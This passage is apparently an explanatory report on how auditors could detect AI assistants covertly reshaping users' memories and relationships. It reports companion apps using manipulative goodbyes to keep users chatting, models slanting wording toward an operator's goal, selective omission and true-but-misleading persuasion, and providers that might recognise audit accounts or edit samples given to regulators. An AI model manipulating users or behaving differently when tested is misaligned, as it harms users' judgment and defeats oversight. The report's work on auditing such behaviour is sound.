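The company may already have the best comparison. Providers can test a change by giving it to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with the rest, which is called an *A/B test*. Ruth could be in such a test without knowing. Because the groups are random, a later difference in how they talk about their friends would be good evidence that the change caused it.

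### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor sees | Who selects it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports donated by users | Real conversations over months | The users who volunteer | Hidden inputs, deleted chats and anything else missing from the export |
| Test accounts | Every message in conversations the auditor stages | The auditor | How the assistant treats long-standing users |
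| Analysis inside the provider | Totals and summaries from a huge number of conversations | Usually the provider | The conversations themselves, and any the provider left out |
| Access compelled by a regulator or court | Whatever the order covers, including internal documents | The authority writes the demand and the company gathers the material | Anything outside the order, and problems the company never looked for |

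The great advantage of donated exports is that the provider doesn't know during a conversation whether the user will later donate it. Their weakness is that donors may not be typical users. Dash and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. Of the 80 people whose files they analysed, 58 were men and about two thirds were under 35. A pattern in that group may not hold for older people or occasional users. Someone embarrassed by months of intimate chats may also refuse to donate, or delete the worst of them first.

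An auditor can use test accounts to change one thing at a time. To investigate Ruth's problem, they could open 400 accounts and tell the assistant in each one that a friend forgot a birthday and then apologised. Half of the accounts, chosen at random, would have saved memories switched on. Some weeks later, the auditor would ask in every account what the friend had done. If the assistant denied the apology more often with memories on, the auditor would have found a cause for this kind of mistake without reading anyone's private chats.

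A provider might recognise an auditor's test accounts from their payment details or regular timing and treat them better. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A staged user also has no real friend to lose, so test accounts can show what an assistant writes but not how it changes anyone's feelings.

When the analysis is done inside the provider, a language model reads the conversations on the company's own servers, and the researchers receive counts or summaries. An auditor looking for emotional drift has to follow the same people over time. The study of ChatGPT's voice mode did this, but the Anthropic study of Claude conversations could not. Linking a person's conversations also makes it easier to identify them, so the details of the privacy rules matter a lot.

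The provider could in principle add data that no user export would reveal to an analysis, such as the hidden inputs and the A/B test groups. It could also choose a flattering sample, or drop the analysis if the results were bad. Outsiders can limit this by fixing the questions and the method in advance and getting the provider to agree to publication whatever the results.

Courts can obtain far more text than volunteers are likely to donate. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case would be an unusually large sample for studying influence on memory, if the court's restrictions allowed that use.

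### An audit of goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues used test accounts to study how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a prepared goodbye chosen at random, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the app's reply.

They did this 200 times on each of six apps. To keep one conversation from affecting the next, they created a new Replika profile every time. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai they picked randomly from the popular characters on the screen.

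Two people then sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted at something the user would miss, or pressed for an answer. A few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye, and some described physically holding the user back. The two people agreed almost perfectly, with scores of 0.91 to 1, where 1 is complete agreement.

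| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | 52–66% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | 50–64% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | 25–37% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | 20–33% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9–18% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | 0–2% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for five apps and excludes Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness. Including Flourish, the average would be 31%. The abstract also describes "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real, since a language model and a prepared list supplied the user's side.

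A Talkie user who saved one of these replies might have found it strange, but she could not have known that more than half of the goodbyes in the audit got similar replies, or that another app gave none in response to 200 goodbyes. The accounts had only just started talking to the apps, so the replies were not a response to a long relationship.

The audit leaves some differences unexplained. The gap between Replika and Character.ai could easily be due to chance. De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish did well because of its purpose, which is plausible, but they tested only one app of that kind. For apps with many characters, the result also depends on which characters were popular that week. And a five-message conversation can't show how an app handles goodbyes with someone who has used it for half a year.

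To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 people. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion gave a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

On average, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after the neutral farewell. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective tactic, a plea that began "I exist solely for you", kept them for 42 seconds. The paper says manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14x", but its averages show nearly 16 times as many messages and six times as much time.

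The researchers' analysis suggests that people stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave. A company that looked only at time spent could mistake the extra time for a success. The experiment measured only a few minutes in one session, so it doesn't show whether such replies make anyone more attached over months.

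### How many conversations are enough?

The goodbye audit got clear results from 200 replies per app because the behaviour was common. An assistant that contradicts a user's earlier account, as Ruth's did, may do so rarely.

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding at least one example in n randomly drawn conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour in 0.1% of conversations and a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditor needs:

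n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

If Ruth has 300 conversations in half a year, she has a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If she does see it, she can't tell whether it is a rare accident or happens to everyone.

An auditor who finds nothing can use the same formula to estimate how common the behavior could still be. When n conversations contain no examples, the true rate is probably below 3/n. For Flourish that limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, which in a popular app could still mean many manipulative goodbyes.

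These calculations assume that the auditor draws each conversation independently. If the behaviour instead affects one user in 1,000 and appears in all of that person's chats, perhaps because of a bad saved memory, it would still be present in about 0.1% of conversations. But an auditor who took 3,000 conversations from 80 donors would have only an 8% chance of including an affected user. To raise that chance, the auditor would need more donors rather than more chats from the same ones.

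Comparing two groups takes more data. Suppose the assistant criticises users' friends in 5% of conversations under the old model and 6% under the new one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of conversations in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

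To detect a difference between rates of 5% and 6%, an auditor needs about 8,100 conversations in each group, or more than 16,000 in total. With 200 replies per app, the goodbye audit could reliably distinguish an app with a rate of 26.5% only from one with a rate of about 39.5% or higher.

For a service with 100 million conversations a day, an increase of one percentage point would mean a million more conversations a day in which the assistant speaks badly of someone's friend.

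### When a language model does the reading

Sixteen thousand conversations are too many to read by hand, so auditors use language models, which make mistakes. Dash and colleagues had two people check 100 saved memories for personal data. The two agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average.

An auditor can estimate what such errors do to a result:

measured rate = true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × share of other cases wrongly flagged

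In the study of delusional chat logs, the model caught about 76% of real cases and wrongly flagged about 12% of the rest. With those error rates, an auditor would measure a true rate of 5% as 15.2% and a true rate of 6% as 15.84%. The one-point difference would shrink to 0.64 points and have more noise around it, so the auditor would need about 50,000 conversations in each group, instead of 8,100, to detect it with the same power.

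Rare behaviours are even harder to detect. If 3,000 conversations included three real cases, this model would produce about 360 false alarms. People would have to read all the flagged conversations to find the two or three real cases among them, and would never see a case the model had missed.

The auditor can calculate the true rate from the measured one, but only with accurate error rates. If the model flagged 15.2% of conversations, the corrected rate would be 5% if the auditor believed the false-alarm rate was 12%, and about 6.5% if the auditor believed it was 11%.

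Error rates that differ between groups are more dangerous than high error rates that are the same in both. Suppose the new assistant writes more warmly than the old one, and the coding model mistakes some of that warmth for manipulation. If the model's false-alarm rate rises from 12% to 13%, the auditor will see a difference of almost one percentage point between two assistants that behave equally well. Analyzing more conversations would not remove this error, and would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. People need to check a random sample from each group separately, including conversations that the model did not flag.

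### Catching an edited sample

Suppose a regulator asks a provider for a random 1% of last year's conversations. Before handing over the sample, the provider removes every conversation in which the assistant contradicted something the user had said earlier. The remaining conversations are genuine, so checking their hashes and signatures reveals nothing wrong.

Users with signed copies could expose an edited sample. Suppose volunteers donate many conversations from the same year, and 500 of them contain such a contradiction. An unedited random 1% sample should include about five of the 500, and the chance that it includes none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If none appear, but the volunteers' other conversations appear at the expected rate, the auditor has strong evidence that somebody edited the sample.

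The volunteers do not need to be typical users for the test to work. It checks only whether the provider sampled evenly from the volunteers' conversations, and a fair sample would be as likely to include their awkward chats as any others.

Without the signatures, the provider could easily claim that the volunteers had invented the 500 conversations. The signatures also help if the provider has rewritten a conversation instead of removing it, because the auditor can compare the two versions. Removing names from a conversation changes its hash, so the auditor would have to match the originals in a secure setting before removing the names.

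It would be better to make editing difficult from the start by having the provider publish one Merkle root covering every account before anyone chooses the sample. Each user's app would check that its account was included. The auditor would then draw random numbers, and the provider would have to produce the matching conversations. If the provider had secretly left out 1% of accounts, checks by 300 randomly chosen users would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

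If it had left out only 0.1%, about 3,000 users would have to check, and the users who had been harmed might be the least likely to do so. All of this also depends on providers signing conversations.

### What do the law and the laboratories' pledges require?

#### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, focusing mainly on their effects on children and teenagers. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) explains that the agency can enforce such orders in court, that companies can contest them, and that they usually lead to a staff report.

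The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires companies to disclose more than any user could find out. Companies must explain how each service uses memories and chat history, what summaries or inferences they make from conversations, and what their research, explicitly including A/B tests, has found about harm. A company official must swear to the answers.

The order requires a "representative sample of Outputs" rather than full logs, and only about listed subjects such as the product's features, risks and handling of personal data. The company gathers this sample itself, and Ruth's conversation about Dana would not belong in it. The order also requires information about each reply the company has linked to harm, which leaves out any harm the company failed to notice. A search found no published results.

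The FTC has a separate, broader investigation under way. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026 but gave no details. It is therefore unclear whether investigators will see conversations or saved memories.

#### California and Illinois

California's first companion-chatbot law gives an auditor almost no information to examine. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must report every year from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information about users. An earlier version of the bill also required regular audits by an independent third party, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text does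 not.

A second law, a child-protection measure known as Adam's Law, brought back audits. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) sets out the timetable. Operators need a first audit by January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and then an independent audit every two years. They must send a summary to the state's attorney general and publish a shorter version.

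In late August, the text of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* defined the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems". An auditor could therefore approve a company's procedures without randomly sampling any conversations. That would be a missed opportunity, because SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks. A test like the goodbye audit could directly check whether chatbots do this.

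The law also requires operators to switch persistent memory off by default for children, with some exceptions from the age of 16. In certain grave cases, such as when operators know that a child has died because of chatbot conversations, they must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This preserves evidence but does not give researchers access to it.

Illinois is due to begin audits in 2028. They will help with questions like Ruth's only if auditors are allowed to examine conversations and saved memories, not just the company's description of its controls.

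#### The European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, an authority would not always have to prove that a company intended the distortion.

However, the ban applies only if the technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed choice and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. If Ruth just remembers the birthday wrongly, the ban probably does not apply. She would have a better argument if the assistant manipulated her into cutting off her only close friend, but she would still have to show significant harm.

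Article 5 of the Act doesn't give users or researchers a right to see logs or saved memories. The authorities that enforce the Act can demand information from companies, which could include those logs and memories, but they would need a reason to investigate. If the influence is covert, they may never have a reason without an audit.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what a researcher needs. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request non-public data to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being. In principle, a request could cover conversation logs and saved memories. But only online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large must comply, and designation requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A private chat with an assistant does not fit either category neatly, though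 a chatbot's search function might qualify. Even then, the company could object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator would have to weigh users' privacy.

#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could, in theory, learn which A/B tests a company is running and ask for an analysis of how conversations differ between the test groups.

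The pledges had another purpose, though. Keith reports that Amodei wanted the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up with more powerful models. An evaluator testing what an unreleased model can do doesn't need Ruth's chats, so access to users' conversations and saved memories would probably require a separate promise, plus the users' consent or strong privacy protections.

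## What influence leaves no trace in an accurate record?

Suppose Ruth has a complete, unaltered transcript that she and the provider both signed, and the assistant never denied Dana's apology or told Ruth anything else false. The assistant could still have changed how she remembers the birthday, and she might read every message without finding out how.

### True events, chosen selectively

In spring, Ruth tells the assistant ten things about Dana, six kind and four unkind. Over the summer, the assistant refers back to them five times, always to an unkind one. If it had picked at random each time, the chance of this would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

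But a good assistant would pick events relevant to the conversation, and if Ruth was complaining about Dana on all five occasions, the unkind events were more relevant. To judge the pattern, she would need to know what an unbiased assistant would have mentioned in the same conversations. OpenAI says that ChatGPT determines which available information is relevant to a reply, and a transcript shows only the result of that selection.

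Timing can matter as much as content. An assistant might bring up the forgotten birthday an hour before Ruth meets Dana for dinner. The record includes the timestamp, but it includes the dinner only if Ruth mentioned it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, describes a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket. He was repeating a familiar gesture but didn't mention the earlier occasion, so a search for reminders of the past would miss it.

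Using true statements to mislead is called *paltering*. Experiments show that mostly accurate statements can mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they also told it to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points. An AI fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's claims in that version as false, so true statements may not explain the whole increase. But belief rose by 5.12 points even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations.

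Requiring accuracy removed about two thirds of the effect, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Most of the theories were false, which limits how much true material can support them. Ruth's friend probably has some real faults, so an assistant could criticise her for months without inventing anything. Political persuasion may be closer to Ruth's case. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), telling a model to fabricate information led it to make more inaccurate claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

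The provider could keep a fuller record by logging, with each reply, the remembered events that its system retrieved but did not use. Ruth could then see whether the assistant had the apology available in June and left it out. She would still have to decide whether the omission was reasonable, though comparisons with other users could give her a baseline.

### The apology that never comes up

An assistant that keeps mentioning the birthday but never the apology fails to remind Ruth of the apology, and could also make it harder for her to remember.

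Psychologists have found this effect in conversations between people. *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* describes an experiment by Cuc and colleagues in which two people learned the same lists of words, grouped by category. One then practised recalling some of the words aloud while the other listened. Listeners tended to forget related words that the speaker had left out. According to *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, researchers have also found the effect with memories of the September 11 attacks.

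One explanation, according to *Memory's Malleability*, is that listeners silently recall the material along with the speaker. Recalling one part of a memory makes related parts harder to recall. In *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this effect only for words that were common examples of their category. If that carries over to personal memories, the apology could become harder for Ruth to recall because she associates it so closely with the birthday. However, these experiments used human speakers, and Ruth may not search her memory the same way when she reads a reply on a screen.

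Ruth can detect this omission because her March message contains the apology. A search would show that she mentioned it once and the assistant never did. She could not detect the omission of something she never told the assistant. If Dana brought a cake round the following week and Ruth didn't write about it, the record would not mention the cake or give any sign that something was missing.

### Ordinary words that lean one way

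"Dana apologised" and "Dana did eventually apologise" can both accurately describe an apology that came the next morning. The second makes Dana sound reluctant, but few readers would question it.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured this kind of slant. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three facts in favour and three against. Each of 12 model set-ups summarised the facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The second set of instructions stated the goal but did not tell the model to mislead anyone.

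With a goal, the models still included about 99% of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts. They changed the order and the wording instead. The researchers compared each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and scored which came first:

order score = 1 if the favourable fact comes first, ½ if they appear together, 0 if it comes second

On average, the goal raised this score by 0.106. A second score, which rated the wording of each fact from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (in favour of it), rose by 0.202. For example, describing a cost of up to $8,900 as "just $8,900" keeps the figure but makes it sound small. The wording shifted significantly in all 12 set-ups, although most models showed almost no overall distortion in legal scenarios.

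A language model rated the wording, which adds some uncertainty, though its ratings agreed substantially with human ones on a sample. The main results also describe the summaries, not their effect on readers. A Yale experiment with chatbot answers about history provides some evidence of such an effect. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports that accurate answers shifted people's opinions even when nobody had asked the chatbot to persuade them. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, called the effects modest but said they could compound with frequent use, which matters for Ruth because she talks to her assistant often.

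A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with most of these summaries. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) makes a similar point about news. The reference summary of one article reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal". Standard measures of summary quality largely miss this difference in framing.

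Slanted wording is easiest to see beside a neutral version of the same facts. Ruth can compare the wording with her own account from March. If she wrote "Dana rang the next morning to apologise" there, the word "eventually" stands out. For events she described less clearly, she could ask another model for a plain summary of her original messages.

### Voice, images and notifications

If Ruth uses voice mode, the assistant might say "Yes, Dana apologised" after a long pause and in a doubtful tone, but the transcript would contain only the words.

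A voice can also change what people use an assistant for. In Phang and colleagues' experiment, participants who could choose their own topics made more small talk if they had the engaging voice. Two users with similar transcripts may have had quite different experiences, although this finding does not show that tone affects memory.

Pictures raise the same problem if the record stores only their file names, since AI-edited images can produce false recollections. Ruth could also get the notification "Do you want to talk about your birthday?" on the morning that Dana's invitation arrives. The influence might also come from another app. Suppose Dana sends a long apology for missing dinner, and the phone summarises it as "Dana can't make dinner". In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its position than people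 who saw none did.

The provider could also sign sound recordings and images, since a hash works just as well on them as on text, and the log could include each notification with the time it appeared. Recordings would take much more space and might capture other people in the room. They would also not help with the phone's summary of Dana's message, because the assistant's provider cannot sign what another company displayed.

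### The same sentence for different purposes

Ruth writes that Dana has cancelled dinner. The assistant replies, "You deserve friends who show up for you." The signed text is the same whether this reply is comfort, an attempt to make her rely on the assistant instead of Dana, or a stock phrase the model learned in training.

A record that also covered the hidden inputs would help if the operator had told the model to discourage other friendships. But the operator might have written only that the company wants people to keep using the service, as nearly every company does. In the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues, such ordinary goals were enough to change the wording. A tendency from training would not appear in the instructions.

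Ruth also cannot work out the purpose from the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed, and the facts it provided mattered more than its stated aim. When the researchers removed the aim of persuading from its instructions but let it provide relevant facts, belief fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from the version instructed to persuade. When they told it to persuade without evidence, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

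#### What makes influence wrong?

Whether Ruth needs to know the purpose depends on what makes influence wrongful. One answer is that the influence is hidden. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. People cannot consent to influence they do not notice, and they may fail to resist it.

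Hidden influence can be harmless, as when a friend's good mood cheers Ruth up without her realising. Manipulation can also be open. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes emotional manipulation that nobody conceals and that the manipulated person sometimes goes along with. If the assistant begs Ruth not to log off, she may see what it is doing and stay anyway. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that treating secrecy as the problem encourages people to ask victims to get better at spotting manipulation, when it may be better to regulate those responsible. A record has the same drawback if users must search it themselves.

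A second answer is that influence is wrong because of the intention behind it. This fits a company that sets out to isolate its users, but it does not fit the careless note about Ruth's birthday well, since nobody meant to mislead her. People also disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, so Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes judging their statements by their effects. He defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse if they had all the relevant available information and enough time to think.

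Suppose Ruth is 70% sure in June that Dana apologised, and would be 95% sure if she reread her March message and her texts from Dana. A reply that tends to lower her confidence to 40% is deceptive by this definition, even if every word is true and nobody intended the result.

One objection is that some ways of influencing people seem wrong whatever the result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that on many accounts of manipulation, the process itself does some harm. If the assistant frightened Ruth into believing something true, she could still object to being frightened.

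Each answer would require something different from a record:

| What makes the influence wrong | What the record would need | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| It was hidden | What Ruth was told about the assistant's aims, and what she noticed at the time | Anything she noticed but did not write down |
| Someone intended it | Operator instructions, company plans and test results | Whether the model itself intended anything |
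| It led her away from what she would believe on reflection | Her beliefs before and after, and her view once she had seen the evidence | What she would have believed without the assistant |

The most useful way to check for influence on memory is to look at its effect, because Ruth's false memory harms her in the same way whether or not anyone planned it. Intention still matters when a court or regulator decides whom to punish. Tarsney thinks measuring effects directly is unrealistic on a large scale, since testing one model would take thousands of hours of human work. He proposes requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the exact model, the prompt and the unedited output. Ruth's task is easier because she has only one person and one question to examine, and a message from March preserves part of her earlier view.

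### Do people notice when an AI steers them?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and which books it had favoured.

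| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked them high in an ordinary search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Showed them first in a chat | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Tried to persuade people in a chat | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Tried to persuade people while hiding it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they accounted for most of the errors. When the chatbot tried to persuade openly, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did usually named the sponsored books.

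Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, which is somewhat reassuring. But in a single session, hidden persuasion still led far more people to sponsored books than search ranking did. The experiment does not show whether people would notice more if they reread the conversation later, as Ruth would.

Emotional influence may be harder to spot than financial influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) found that 13.2% of people who discussed a financial decision with one manipulative agent, and 28.9% of those who did so with another, mentioned signs of a hidden motive. In emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, not significantly higher than the 2.5% for a neutral agent. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, so some people may have noticed one without mentioning it.

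People can notice an AI's influence and still be swayed by it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants recognised that an AI's use of their personal information had influenced them, but their rankings of the options still shifted.

More explicit disclosure could work better than the warning and labels in the book experiment, which had no significant effect on what people chose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested more explicit disclosure in conversations about British policy and found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. One group saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation began. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ, but the 2026 result is a reason to show users the instructions beforehand instead of keeping them only for an auditor.

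### A reader who has already changed her mind

By September, Ruth's beliefs may affect how she reads the record. Suppose her March message says, "Dana laughed and said sorry, she felt awful." In March she took the laugh as embarrassment, but now she might take it as mockery. The record is accurate, and she has found the right passage, yet it seems to support her false memory.

She may also trust the assistant more because it influenced her. When Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people it had argued into a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. Someone in Ruth's position might therefore ask the same assistant to summarize what the log means, and then not open the original. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less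 likely to click on the links that followed.

It would be safer to ask someone who doesn't know what Ruth now thinks. She could give a friend the March messages without explaining the disagreement and ask how Dana comes across. A different AI model could also help if it has no access to her saved memories. Giannouris and colleagues found slanted wording in every set-up they tested, so switching models would help only because Ruth could give the new one neutral instructions.

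Corrections can work even on people whom an AI has misled. In the same experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation rebutted the false claims from the first, and belief fell by 19.2 points, ending up lower than at the start. But that method requires false claims to rebut. If the assistant told Ruth only true things about Dana, a correction would have to supply what the assistant left out.

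### How often do people check?

All of this depends on someone opening the record. A search found no direct figure for how often people reread old chats or review their saved memories.

The closest large dataset comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which analysed household browsing records. It counted 263,008 ChatGPT conversations and 409,133 sessions, starting a new session whenever more than an hour passed before someone loaded the same conversation again. About 36% of sessions were therefore returns to a conversation from the same month, though many of these people were probably continuing the chat rather than checking it. Because the count treats each month separately, it doesn't measure returns to conversations from earlier months.

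People who do go back to old conversations often want something specific. In *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), a study of ten people who analyse data with AI, several participants went back to find a particular chart or result. Someone doing that could easily miss a slow change in how the assistant talks about a friend of theirs.

Warnings may not lead to more careful checking. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) gave people AI-written paragraphs expressing their own political views and let them edit the text. Only 23.1% edited it, and warnings that AI can distort a writer's opinions had no reliable effect on that rate. This is only indirect evidence, because some of those who made no edits may have read the paragraph carefully and liked it.

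Users are also rarely prompted to look at their saved memories, since ChatGPT created nearly all of them without being asked. Zaman and Hoque found no significant demographic differences in this pattern. However, two of the companion users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* talked about inspecting, changing or deleting what the system had stored.

Users who verify their histories can also protect users who don't, but only against some kinds of interference. If 1% of users verify their histories and a provider alters 1,000 histories at random, the chance that it avoids all the verified ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. An app could run that check automatically. But verification doesn't help if the assistant has mentioned Ruth's birthday five times and never mentioned Dana's apology. Somebody has to read those messages and question them, and Ruth has no reason to look if she is already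 certain that Dana never apologised.
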